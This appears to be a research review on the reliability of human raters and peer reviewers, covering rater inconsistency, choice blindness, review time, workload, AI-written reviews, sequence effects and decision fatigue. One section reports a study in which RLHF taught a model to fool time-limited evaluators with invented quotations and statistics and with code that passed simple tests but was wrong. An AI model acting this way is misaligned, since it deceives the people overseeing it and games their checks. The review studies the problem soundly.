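Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters judged the same replies both in pairs and singly. A rater's preferences in the two formats matched 60% of the time, about as often as two different people matched when both judged pairs. After correction for chance, raters agreed somewhat more with themselves (0.50) than with others (0.40). The replies that divided raters in one format were mostly different from those that divided them in the other. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how the question is asked or from raters wavering, and less from particular replies being inherently divisive.

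### When researchers swapped the choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choice was secretly swapped. The experiment draws on research into choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and immediately objected to only 13% of the swaps.

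Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one reply under a heading that described it as the participant's selection and asked for a written reason. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the reply the participant had rejected. It didn't label the reply A or B, and it no longer showed the other reply.

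Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected reply instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is the share of swaps that participants didn't object to, not an error rate for preference labels. They had made their choices before the swap, and those choices could all have been sensible. Some may also have noticed the swap without objecting. The written reason fitted the reply they had originally chosen in 69 cases and the swapped one in 42, and was too vague to tell in 71. Nine people who had raised no objection described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu points out that real platforms often keep both replies on screen and may not ask for reasons,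 so the rate there could differ.

The experiment raises more doubt about using written justifications to check rating quality. If people can explain a choice they didn't make, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that they had a good reason for their actual choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 5.9% of raters' explanations mentioned style and took this as a sign that its guidelines had kept raters focused on substance. The low figure could also mean that style influenced raters without their realising it or mentioning it.

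Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, a kappa of about 0.12 on a balanced choice. Wu estimates that the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies label noise of 10–15%, which looks too low. Under the simple model, 63% agreement means that crowdworkers are wrong 25% of the time if they are as accurate as the researchers, and 37% if the researchers are always right.

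### Answers without a preference

Some raters may have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random between surveys. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes because people give them without holding a real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contains non-attitudes too.

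The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a standard greeting in answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they saw nothing in the content to have an opinion about, and another 14 as preferences made up on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model could seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also inferred the cause from the content, and inattention could produce the same scores. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

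The team's best-known result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. According to the abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average scores by over 13 points. The measure of inconsistency doesn't compare two answers to the same question, which matters a great deal when interpreting this result.

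Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater with at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated how much the scores varied within that theme. They divided this by the variation expected among the same number of scores drawn at random from all of that rater's scores. They counted the scores as consistent if the ratio was well below 1, and as unstable if it was 1 or more.

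This ratio is a flawed measure of consistency because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two people each score ten prompts, five about self-harm and five harmless. A strict rater gives all five self-harm prompts 90 and the rest 10, for a ratio of 0. A lenient rater gives only the most dangerous prompt 90 and the rest 10, for a ratio of about 2. Each rater might repeat exactly the same scores next week, yet by this measure the strict rater is highly consistent and the lenient one is erratic.

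Raters with higher ratios also judged prompts less harmful overall, with a correlation of −0.65. The measure itself would tend to give permissive raters higher ratios, which may partly explain the correlation, though the researchers interpreted it as evidence that unstable raters are more permissive.

The headline 13-point gap is the difference in average score between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. To count flipped classifications, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the majority changed for 17 prompts when they used only consistent raters and for 11 when they used only inconsistent ones. The headline 18.6% may combine the two counts, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and 28 is 18.6%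 of about 150. Random halves of the raters would have been a useful comparison, because prompts near the dividing line can flip whichever raters remain.

Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove a minority view, because it would exclude people who find fewer things harmful, some of whom may have thought carefully about their ratings. The filter wouldn't obviously exclude one social group, since demographic, political and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency. Omar and colleagues warn that forcing high agreement can erase the variation a study sets out to measure. Discarding the labels that differ most, as the HelpSteer teams did, carries the same risk.

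Repeating identical items is a fairer test because a lenient rater with stable views would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend doing this for 5–8% of each rater's work, preferably in a different session. They leave open whether filtering on consistency would improve a reward model.

Neither Wu nor Ghafouri and colleagues measured fatigue. Wu's participants judged only 20 pairs each, and Ghafouri and colleagues didn't compare changes in a person's scores with how long they had been working. A person who scores the same greeting at 10 and later at 100 may be tired or may have no opinion about greetings.

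## How long do reviewers and raters spend, and does more time help?

Reviewers usually report spending three to eight hours on a manuscript or grant application, while a rater may have only a few minutes for each item. Reviews that took longer tend to be somewhat better, at least up to about three hours. But this doesn't show that giving a hurried person more time would improve their judgment.

### Journal reviewers

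*Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations* (Barnett, Allen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed reviewers at three journals after they had submitted their reviews. Among 398 reviews, the median took 3 hours, and the middle half took between 2 and 6 hours.

Larger surveys give higher numbers. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, cite averages of 8.5 hours from 2008 and 6 hours among 3,597 randomly selected reviewers in 2009, and a median of 5 hours in 2016. These figures differ partly because some are averages and one is a median, and a few very long reviews raise the average but barely move the median. A post on Academia Stack Exchange gives a median of 5 hours and an average of 8.4 for what is probably the same 2016 survey. In SciPinion's *scipoll insights the current state of scientific peer review activity*, a company poll, 41% of respondents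 typically took 2–4 hours, 31% took 4–8 hours and 22% took longer.

Review time also depends on what the reviewer has to do. Evaluators for The Unjournal, which organises evaluations of research papers, reported spending a median of 8 hours, with a range of 3 to 32 (Reinstein, 2025, *Inside The Unjournal*). *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes of a scientist-designed peer-review model that separates quality and impact* describes a trial in which reviewers estimated 3.5 hours for judging both the quality and the impact of a paper, and 1.7 hours for judging only its impact.

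All these figures are reviewers' own estimates, and Aczel and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how long they work. The closest they found to an objective measure was the average review length in one large database, about 390 words, but that doesn't measure hours worked.

Widely quoted totals for peer review are based on the same estimates. Social Science Space (2018) puts the worldwide total at 68.5 million hours a year, which equals the reviewing platform Publons' estimate of 13.7 million reviews multiplied by five hours. But five hours is the median time per review, and a total requires the average. Using the average of 8.4 hours gives 115 million hours.

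The wait for a review is also much longer than the time spent working on it. In Barnett and colleagues' sample, a median of 56 days passed between submission and review, but the work took only about 3 hours. A journal that shortens its deadlines may therefore cut the wait without making reviewers read faster.

### Grant and conference reviewers

In the most recent large study of grant reviewers, the median time spent on each application was 5 hours. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, analysed answers from 627 people who had reviewed for the UK's Medical Research Council or its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The median was 4 hours for professors and 6 for lecturers. It was also 4 hours for reviewers who had recently handled many applications, and 6 for those who had handled few. Only 13% of the reviewers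 contacted replied, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious or had more free time than most.

Panel members estimated that they spent 33 hours preparing for a meeting, but that covers every application they had to prepare, so the time for each one could still be short. Pollitt and colleagues also cite a study of Horizon 2020, a European Union research programme, in which the reviewers of a proposal together spent four to six days on it. In *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) interviewed reviewers of French hospital research and found that the time spent on each application and the way it was assessed both varied among reviewers.

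Researchers have had to assume how long reviews for AI conferences take. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate that the first round of reviewing for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years, assuming three hours for each of 125,048 reviews. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), they assume two hours per review, which would reduce the total to 125 working years.

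### Minutes for raters

Raters' time per item ranges from about a minute to more than an hour. The experts who compared professional work for *GDPval* averaged over an hour per comparison. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give one minute as an example of how long untrained, anonymous users may spend on a judgment when feedback is crowdsourced. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models, collects this kind of feedback. In their own experiment, they allowed 3 minutes for a reading question and 10 minutes for a computer program, following earlier studies. Raters may also speed up during a session, which a single figure would not show.

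| Source | Item | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | Journal manuscript | Median 3 hours | Survey after each review |
| Aczel and colleagues | Journal manuscript | Averages of 6 and 8.5 hours; median 5 hours | Three earlier surveys |
| Reinstein | Research paper | Median 8 hours | Evaluators' own reports |
| Pollitt and colleagues | Grant application | Median 5 hours | Survey, 13% response |
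| Arbuzov and colleagues | Conference paper | 3 hours | Assumption |
| Wen and colleagues | Reading question | At most 3 minutes | Imposed limit |
| Wen and colleagues | Computer program | At most 10 minutes | Imposed limit |

A few minutes can be plenty for a short reply, so it helps to compare the time available with the time needed to read the material once. The median F1000Research paper in Barnett and colleagues' sample had about 3,250 words, which takes 14 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A three-hour review takes about 13 times as long, including the time spent writing the report.

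The passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is very roughly 3,750 words, or 16 minutes of reading. The evaluators had at most three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of a typical passage, so they had to skim or search for the relevant part.

### Do longer reviews turn out better?

The best-known evidence comes from Black and colleagues (1998), who studied reviews written for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Editors and manuscript authors rated reviews higher when reviewers had spent more time on them, up to three hours but not beyond.

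*Being critical and constructive*, a guide for librarians who review papers, contrasts this result with a study that linked spending four hours or more to better reviews. Both results can be true, because even if quality stops rising at three hours, reviews that took four hours or more will still be better on average than a group that includes one-hour reviews.

Other evidence that more time helps is weaker. At another medical journal, reviewers who spent more time wrote better reviews, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included other reviewer characteristics. A study of what predicts good reviewing did not examine time spent, so *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (Kulstad, 2007), a letter about the study, suggested adding it as a possible predictor.

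Barnett and colleagues tested whether reviewers who spend longer are more certain of their recommendation. They asked each reviewer to divide 100% among the possible recommendations, such as acceptance, minor revision, major revision and rejection. Only 23% of reviewers put all 100% on one option, and time spent didn't predict how certain they were. Certainty doesn't measure the quality of a review, since a reviewer can be certain and wrong, or learn from a second reading that the paper is harder to judge than it seemed.

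### Why the link may not be cause and effect

In these studies, reviewers chose how long to work. Conscientious reviewers may spend longer and also write better reviews for other reasons, such as knowing the methods well or caring about the journal. Making a careless reviewer spend another hour wouldn't give them those qualities.

The manuscript can also affect both the length of time spent on a review and the review's quality. A manuscript with many interesting problems gives the reviewer more to write about, so the review takes longer, and editors may rate it highly because it is so detailed.

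Differences between reviewers can also hide a real benefit of spending more time. Suppose an expert would find six of a paper's ten flaws in two hours and eight in four hours, while a novice would find three in two hours and six in five hours. If the expert stops after two hours and the novice after five, both find six flaws, so time seems to make no difference even though each would find more with more time.

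The levelling off at three hours could have a similar explanation. The slowest reviewers may include people struggling with an unfamiliar topic, which fits the UK grant data, where the least experienced reviewers took longest. Errors in self-reported time would also blur any real relationship. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to spend, say, one or four hours on the same paper, then count the known flaws they found.

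### Three to ten minutes with a persuasive model

Wen and colleagues studied people judging AI outputs under a time limit. To find out whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only better at convincing people that it is accurate, they compared the same model before and after RLHF on tasks with known correct answers.

For the reading task, the model saw a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and wrote an argument for it. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelance platform Upwork. Each evaluator had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

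For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, the researchers sampled 250 questions, showed no evaluator the same question twice, and didn't reveal which version of the model produced an output.

RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the share of outputs that were correct barely changed. Evaluators also made more mistakes, and their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they judged correct, rose sharply. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

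| Task and source of the reward | All judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, since the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in each case. In the first reading experiment, they were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing.

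Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first reading experiment, 76% in the second and 90% in the programming experiment. This happened even though the researchers had used a training stage to remove people who performed badly or simply agreed with the model.

### How the model fooled them

After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, which evaluators noticed quickly. Checking an invented quotation takes longer, because the evaluator has to search the passage for it.

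Wrong programs also became harder to catch. They were more tangled, so evaluators relied more on running tests, but the programs often passed the simple tests evaluators wrote. One program passed four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was 100% confident it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test set.

More time might have helped with some of these errors, since three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions. On these questions, the evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed for the RLHF version and 540 for the earlier version. They also wrote slightly more tests for the RLHF programs but made more mistakes.

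But Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same limits, three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, so the increase of 24.1 points measures the effect of RLHF on people working under a fixed limit. To measure the effect of the limit, researchers would have to show the same outputs to similar evaluators with, for example, 3, 10 and 30 minutes. If the gap between the models with and without RLHF shrank as the limit rose, time pressure would explain part of it.

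Hurried training labels also can't explain the whole effect. In the first reading experiment, the reward model learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit. In the programming experiment, the reward came from two simple automatic tests, which the researchers used to imitate how people check programs. Time pressure in these two experiments came only later, when people evaluated the finished models. Only the Chatbot Arena preferences may have included many quick judgments, and the false positive rate rose by about the same amount there (23.5 points) as in the other experiments.

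The flaws in the reward seem to matter more. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, its accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the size of the effect could be quite different for current models.

### More time or more people?

An organisation with extra hours could give each person longer or ask more people. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated adding reviewers for ICLR 2027, where papers had received an average of 3.09 reviews. Raising this to 3.9 would take about 33,000 more reviews and fifty more working years. They defined a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' opinions have in common. The extra reviews raised the share of accepted papers that were in the top 32% by this measure only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

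The same fifty years would give every existing reviewer about 47 more minutes per paper. If the levelling off at the BMJ is a real limit and conference reviewers already spend three hours, the extra minutes would help little. If they spend one or two hours, the extra minutes could help more than the extra reviews.

Whether to add raters or give each one more time depends on why raters make mistakes. Extra raters help when each one is more likely to be right than wrong. In the first reading experiment, a typical evaluator accepted 65.1% of the RLHF model's wrong answers. If three evaluators judged each answer independently, and every wrong answer were equally convincing, the majority would accept 72% of them. For the earlier version of the model, the same vote would lower the acceptance rate from 41.0% to about 37%. Majority voting would therefore worsen evaluations of the more persuasive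 RLHF model, whereas extra time would at least give each evaluator a chance to find the invented quotation.

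## Do heavy loads and long runs of decisions make reviewers judge worse?

Reviewers blame heavy workloads for poor reviews, but the quality of conference reviews has not clearly declined even though submissions have multiplied. People do judge an item differently depending on what they judged just before it. Researchers dispute whether tiredness also changes decisions, and the most careful test found at most a small effect.

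### How many reviews people do

Bogner and Verdecchia (2026), in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 120 researchers who had reviewed at least one paper in the previous year. They estimate that the average respondent wrote 25 to 32 reviews a year, about two-thirds of them for conferences, but 14 people wrote more than 36 conference reviews each. Earlier surveys of journal reviewers found a median of five hours per review. At that rate, the average respondent's reviews would take three to four working weeks a year. Two-thirds of respondents called their load high or very high.

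When asked what most often kept them from writing better reviews, 110 of the 120 respondents chose workload, 64 chose papers too far from their expertise, and 51 chose weak incentives or a lack of recognition. Eighty-two also complained that other people's reviews of the same papers were often shallow or very short. While 103 rated their own reviews as high or very high quality, only 29 said this of the reviews they received. The survey didn't test whether the busiest people wrote the worst reviews.

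Researchers decline review invitations from journals more often than from conferences. Of the 120 respondents, 73 had declined between three and ten journal invitations in the past year, while a typical respondent had declined one or two conference invitations. Respondents weren't asked why, but Bogner and Verdecchia suspect that people prefer conference committees because membership is visible and helps their careers, whereas hardly anyone notices a journal review. Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, likewise argue that many institutions give reviewing little weight in promotion decisions. Journals also send a separate invitation for every paper, which explains part of the gap.

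Submissions to a conference can grow much faster than each reviewer's load. At ASE, a software engineering conference, submissions nearly tripled from 408 in 2020 to 1,136 in 2025, but the committee also grew, from 148 members to 326. Parra and colleagues calculate that the average load rose by only 26%, from 8.27 to 10.45 papers. Rapid recruitment can also change the quality of reviews, because new reviewers may have less experience. A fall in quality at a growing conference would therefore not prove that reviewers were overloaded.

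More direct evidence on load comes from students who grade each other's work. According to *Optimizing Peer Grading* (2025), a review of this research, many studies indicate that asking each student for more than five reviews can lead them to disengage or rush their grading. But students often grade because a course requires it, and five pieces of coursework are very different from five research papers.

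### Has quality fallen as submissions rose?

In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) looked for a decline in the reviews themselves. They sampled about 1,000 reviews from each year at ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language technology. They measured how much each review contained, whether authors could act on its criticisms, and whether it tied its claims to specific parts of the paper. They averaged six measurements to get the final score. Some came from language models and others were simple counts of things like requests and references to sections.

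The median score did not consistently decline at any of the three venues, and the worst tenth of reviews did not get consistently worse. The researchers suggest that people may notice more bad reviews simply because there are more reviews. If 10% of reviews are poor, a conference with 10,000 reviews has 1,000 poor ones, and a conference with 75,000 has 7,500.

The scores correlated moderately to strongly (0.5 to 0.8) with human ratings of review quality. But they don't measure whether a reviewer's criticisms are correct. A reviewer can misread a proof and still write a long, specific report with page numbers. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review also publish only some of their reviews, mostly of accepted papers, so the worst reviews may be missing.

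Other measures of ICLR reviews are less reassuring. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports that the average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, then shrank to 439 by 2026. Review scores also became worse predictors of citations. For papers based on proofs, the correlation between a paper's average score and its citation rank within its year fell from 0.55 for 2019–2023 to 0.38 for 2024–2025. The drop was similar for papers based on benchmarks. Some of the drop may be because recent papers have had less time to collect citations, which makes their ranks noisier.

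If heavy loads make reviewers careless, reviewers should disagree with each other more. Arbuzov and colleagues checked this for ICLR from 2023 to 2025, when the number of reviewed papers grew 2.4-fold and the rating scale stayed the same. The variance among first-round ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. But the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, so a single rating became a weaker guide to how a paper compared with others. These figures imply that the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of rating variance due to differences between papers, fell from about 0.24 to 0.19.

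Arbuzov and colleagues conclude that carelessness was not the cause, and that either clearly strong papers became rarer or reviewers became reluctant to give high scores. Their data can't separate these explanations. Reluctance could itself be a sign of low effort, since a reviewer who has only skimmed a paper may give it a borderline score to be safe. That would reduce both variances, as happened here.

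Load can also make decisions worse without making any reviewer worse. For ICLR 2027, submissions more than doubled, papers had fewer reviews each in early November than a year earlier, and the conference replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance by the reviewers' shared standard was 5.4 percentage points lower than in 2026. Noisier ratings caused only 0.7 points of the drop. The other 4.7 came from having fewer reviews and a coarser scale, which left many papers tied at the cutoff.

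All of these studies compare one year with another. None follows individual reviewers to see whether their work gets worse when they take on more papers, which would be a much better test of the effect of load.

### Handing the review to a chatbot

An overloaded reviewer can now get a chatbot to write the review. In *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), Parra and colleagues cite estimates that AI wrote more than 15,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 in full, or 21% of the total, and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. The estimates come from Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text.

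Using AI to write reviews could bias decisions as well as save time. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares 9,000 AI-written and 9,000 human-written ICLR reviews of papers about language models. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human-written ones, though the two groups may have covered papers of different quality. If many reviewers rely on the same few chatbots, the chatbots' mistakes also become a shared bias.

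In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, to one of two policies. One banned language models completely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. The policy made almost no difference to scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

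That result doesn't show that handing over a whole review is harmless, because neither policy allowed it. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The true numbers may be higher, since Pangram's software classified only 52.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written. But Kim and colleagues cite research showing that such detectors often mistake human reviews polished with AI for fully AI-written ones.

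Respondents often blamed rule-breaking on workload and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Bogner and Verdecchia cite an earlier study in which AI-assisted reviews were more common from reviewers who had little confidence and submitted close to the deadline. Both findings fit with busy people delegating more, but people also submit late because they procrastinate. A better test would compare how often the same reviewers use a chatbot when they have two papers and when they have six. Raters are also tempted to use chatbots, and some OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for doing so.

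### When the last decision affects the next

A reviewer may also judge an item differently because of what came before it, which is called a sequence effect. To detect one, researchers need the order to be close to random, because an organiser might otherwise have put the strongest applications first, for example.

*The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2021) examines funding decisions at a large professional services firm. Between 2006 and 2008, a panel of five senior managers met on 16 days to decide which internal research projects to fund. A secretary grouped the applications by field, then ordered them within each field by surname, by application number or at random. The panel discussed them in that order and decided each one before moving on. Of the 588 decisions analysed, 28.7% were rejections and 37.8% granted the full amount.

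If the panel had just funded a project, the next one received a 23% smaller share of the money it had asked for, according to the researchers' model. The next project's chance of receiving any money also appeared to fall, for example from 75% to 66%, but this estimate was less certain (p < 0.10).

Criscuolo and colleagues expected the effect to grow as the panel tired. They estimate that towards the end of a meeting, a project that followed a funded one lost 55% of its share instead of 23%. Their coefficients also imply that until about the tenth project of the day, following a funded project carried no penalty and may even have been an advantage, though this part of the estimate is imprecise.

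This pattern fits fatigue but doesn't establish it, because nobody measured how tired the panel was. The secretary also arranged the fields alphabetically, with acoustics before bridges and electrical engineering, so the projects discussed late in the meeting came from different fields than the early ones. If the panel was more inclined to ration money in the later fields, the effect would grow during the day even if nobody got tired.

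The sequence effect was also stronger when the panel member who introduced a project to the others had more material to present at that meeting. A heavy load could lead presenters to prepare less and rely more on the mood left by the last decision. Discussion among five people didn't remove the effect, probably because they had all just made the same decision. Criscuolo and colleagues suggest having panel members first judge the projects alone, each in a different random order, so that the order doesn't bias them all in the same direction.

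Funding one project hurt the next even after the researchers accounted for the money left, so a shrinking budget doesn't fully explain the effect. They favour a version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have just seen a good project expect the next one to be worse. The penalty was larger after two funded projects in a row, which fits this explanation.

### A contrast effect in 29,000 interviews

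A much larger study found a similar effect but a different pattern over time. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2021) analysed 29,466 interviews for a German student scholarship. Each interviewer saw about 12 candidates over two days, in a nearly random order. Two other interviewers assessed each candidate independently, one in another interview and one in a group discussion. Their ratings provided a measure of the candidate's quality that didn't depend on the first interviewer.

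Interviewers voted to admit a candidate 37% of the time on average, but were about 6 percentage points less likely to do so right after voting to admit the previous one. The final decision combined three ratings, and the next candidate's chance of admission still fell by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 25%.

Radbruch and Schiprowski attribute this mainly to a contrast effect, in which a candidate looks weaker after a strong one and stronger after a weak one. Two votes in favour in a row hurt the next candidate no more than one did, whereas the gambler's fallacy would predict more harm after two. Even among previous candidates who had received the same vote, quality still affected how interviewers judged the next candidate. The effect was strongest when two successive candidates had similar backgrounds. Interviewers could revise their ratings after meeting everyone, but this didn't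 remove the effect.

The effect of the previous candidate shrank over the weekend, from about 10 percentage points in the first half of Saturday to about 3 in the second half of Sunday. It should have grown if tiredness made people rely more on the last case. The researchers suggest it shrank because interviewers had by then met more candidates to compare each new one with. The effect was also smaller after longer breaks. It was 7.0 points when less than an hour separated two interviews, 4.2 after a longer gap and close to zero overnight. Either rest or a fading memory of the previous candidate could explain this.

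The interview study is about 50 times larger than the panel study and had a separate measure of each candidate's quality, so it is better evidence about how sequence effects change over time, at least for individuals. The difference in settings could also matter, since only the panel made final decisions one by one.

Contrast may be less of a problem for preference labels. A rater who has just seen two excellent replies may think less of both replies in the next pair, but this needn't change which of the two they prefer. It could, however, lower the score they give a single reply. If a platform gives every rater a different random order, the remaining effect becomes mostly random error, which averaging reduces.

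### Parole hearings and bank loans

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people and pushes them towards the choice that takes the least effort. In the best-known example, a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues found that judges in Israel were much more likely to grant parole early in the day or just after a food break. The researchers took this to mean that tired judges fell back on the easy option of denying parole.

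*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) describes two explanations from critics that don't involve tiredness. The cases may not have come in random order, and the effect could be partly a statistical artefact if approvals take longer than rejections. Suppose an approval takes ten minutes and a rejection five, and a judge avoids starting a case that looks unlikely to finish before the next break. With seven minutes left, the judge will hear only cases heading for rejection. The approval rate then drops just before every break, even if the judge isn't tired.

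Baer and Schnall looked for fatigue in 26,501 decisions on requests to change loan terms, made by 30 bank credit officers who handled an average of 46 requests a day. For a typical request, the estimated approval rate was 36.3% before 11:00. It was 4.2 percentage points lower between 13:00 and 14:00, recovered by 15:00, and was 3.8 points lower again after 17:00. Using data on later repayments, the researchers estimated that approving requests at the early-morning rate all day would have brought in about $509,000 more over the month studied.

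However, the bank didn't record when officers took breaks, so the researchers had to use time of day as a proxy for tiredness. Different kinds of request may arrive at different times, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences the bank recorded.

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, collected 82 papers, 72 of them quantitative. They found significant effects in 45% of the cases where researchers had tested for decision fatigue. That is far more than the 5% expected by chance if fatigue had no effect and every researcher had planned a single test. But researchers can define fatigue by time of day, hours worked, number of decisions or time since a break, and they can count many changes as signs of it. Someone who tries ten independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist has a 40% chance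 of at least one significant result. Maier and colleagues found that researchers had defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

### Tired and fresh nurses, same afternoon

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). They chose their tests using earlier data, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most interesting result. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only a small part of it.

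The most informative test compared nurses' ratings between 13:00 and 17:00, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked an average of 0.6 hours and taken about four. The system gave both groups calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, and the same staff rotated between the shifts. A difference in their ratings was therefore unlikely to come from different callers or different kinds of nurse.

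The researchers expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is safe and avoids further questions. They also expected tired nurses to choose more often the rating they usually gave for a given type of complaint. They tested both predictions again by comparing calls just before and just after a break. In the table, $d$ is the difference in standard deviations, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

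| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Estimated effect of fatigue (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late or early in shift | Urgency | 9,648 | $d$ = 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Late or early in shift | Nurse's usual rating | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| Before or after a break | Urgency | 3,794 | $d$ = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |
| Before or after a break | Nurse's usual rating | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |

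A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, a factor of 22 means the results were 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had an effect in the expected direction.

That number depends on how large an effect the second hypothesis allows, and for the shift comparison the range was extremely wide. It put about two-thirds of the weight on differences of more than four points, which are impossible on a scale from 0 to 4. If the true effect is small, a hypothesis weighted towards enormous effects fits the data poorly, so the comparison easily favours "no effect". In a rough recalculation, with a range that fits the modest effects the study was designed to detect, the Bayes factor for urgency late in the shift becomes about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way. For the usual rating it is about 2.4 in favour of no effect. The two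 break comparisons still favour no effect by at least 10 to 1.

According to the study's intervals, six extra hours of work raised urgency ratings by between 0 and 0.15 points on the five-level scale. This rules out the large effects that made decision fatigue famous, but not a small one.

It also shows that time of day can be a misleading measure of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00 and 19.3% at around 18:00. The rise probably reflects who calls in the evening, when doctors' surgeries are closed, rather than decision fatigue, because nurses who had worked all day and nurses who had just arrived gave similar ratings to callers from the same hours. The same problem could affect the bank study.

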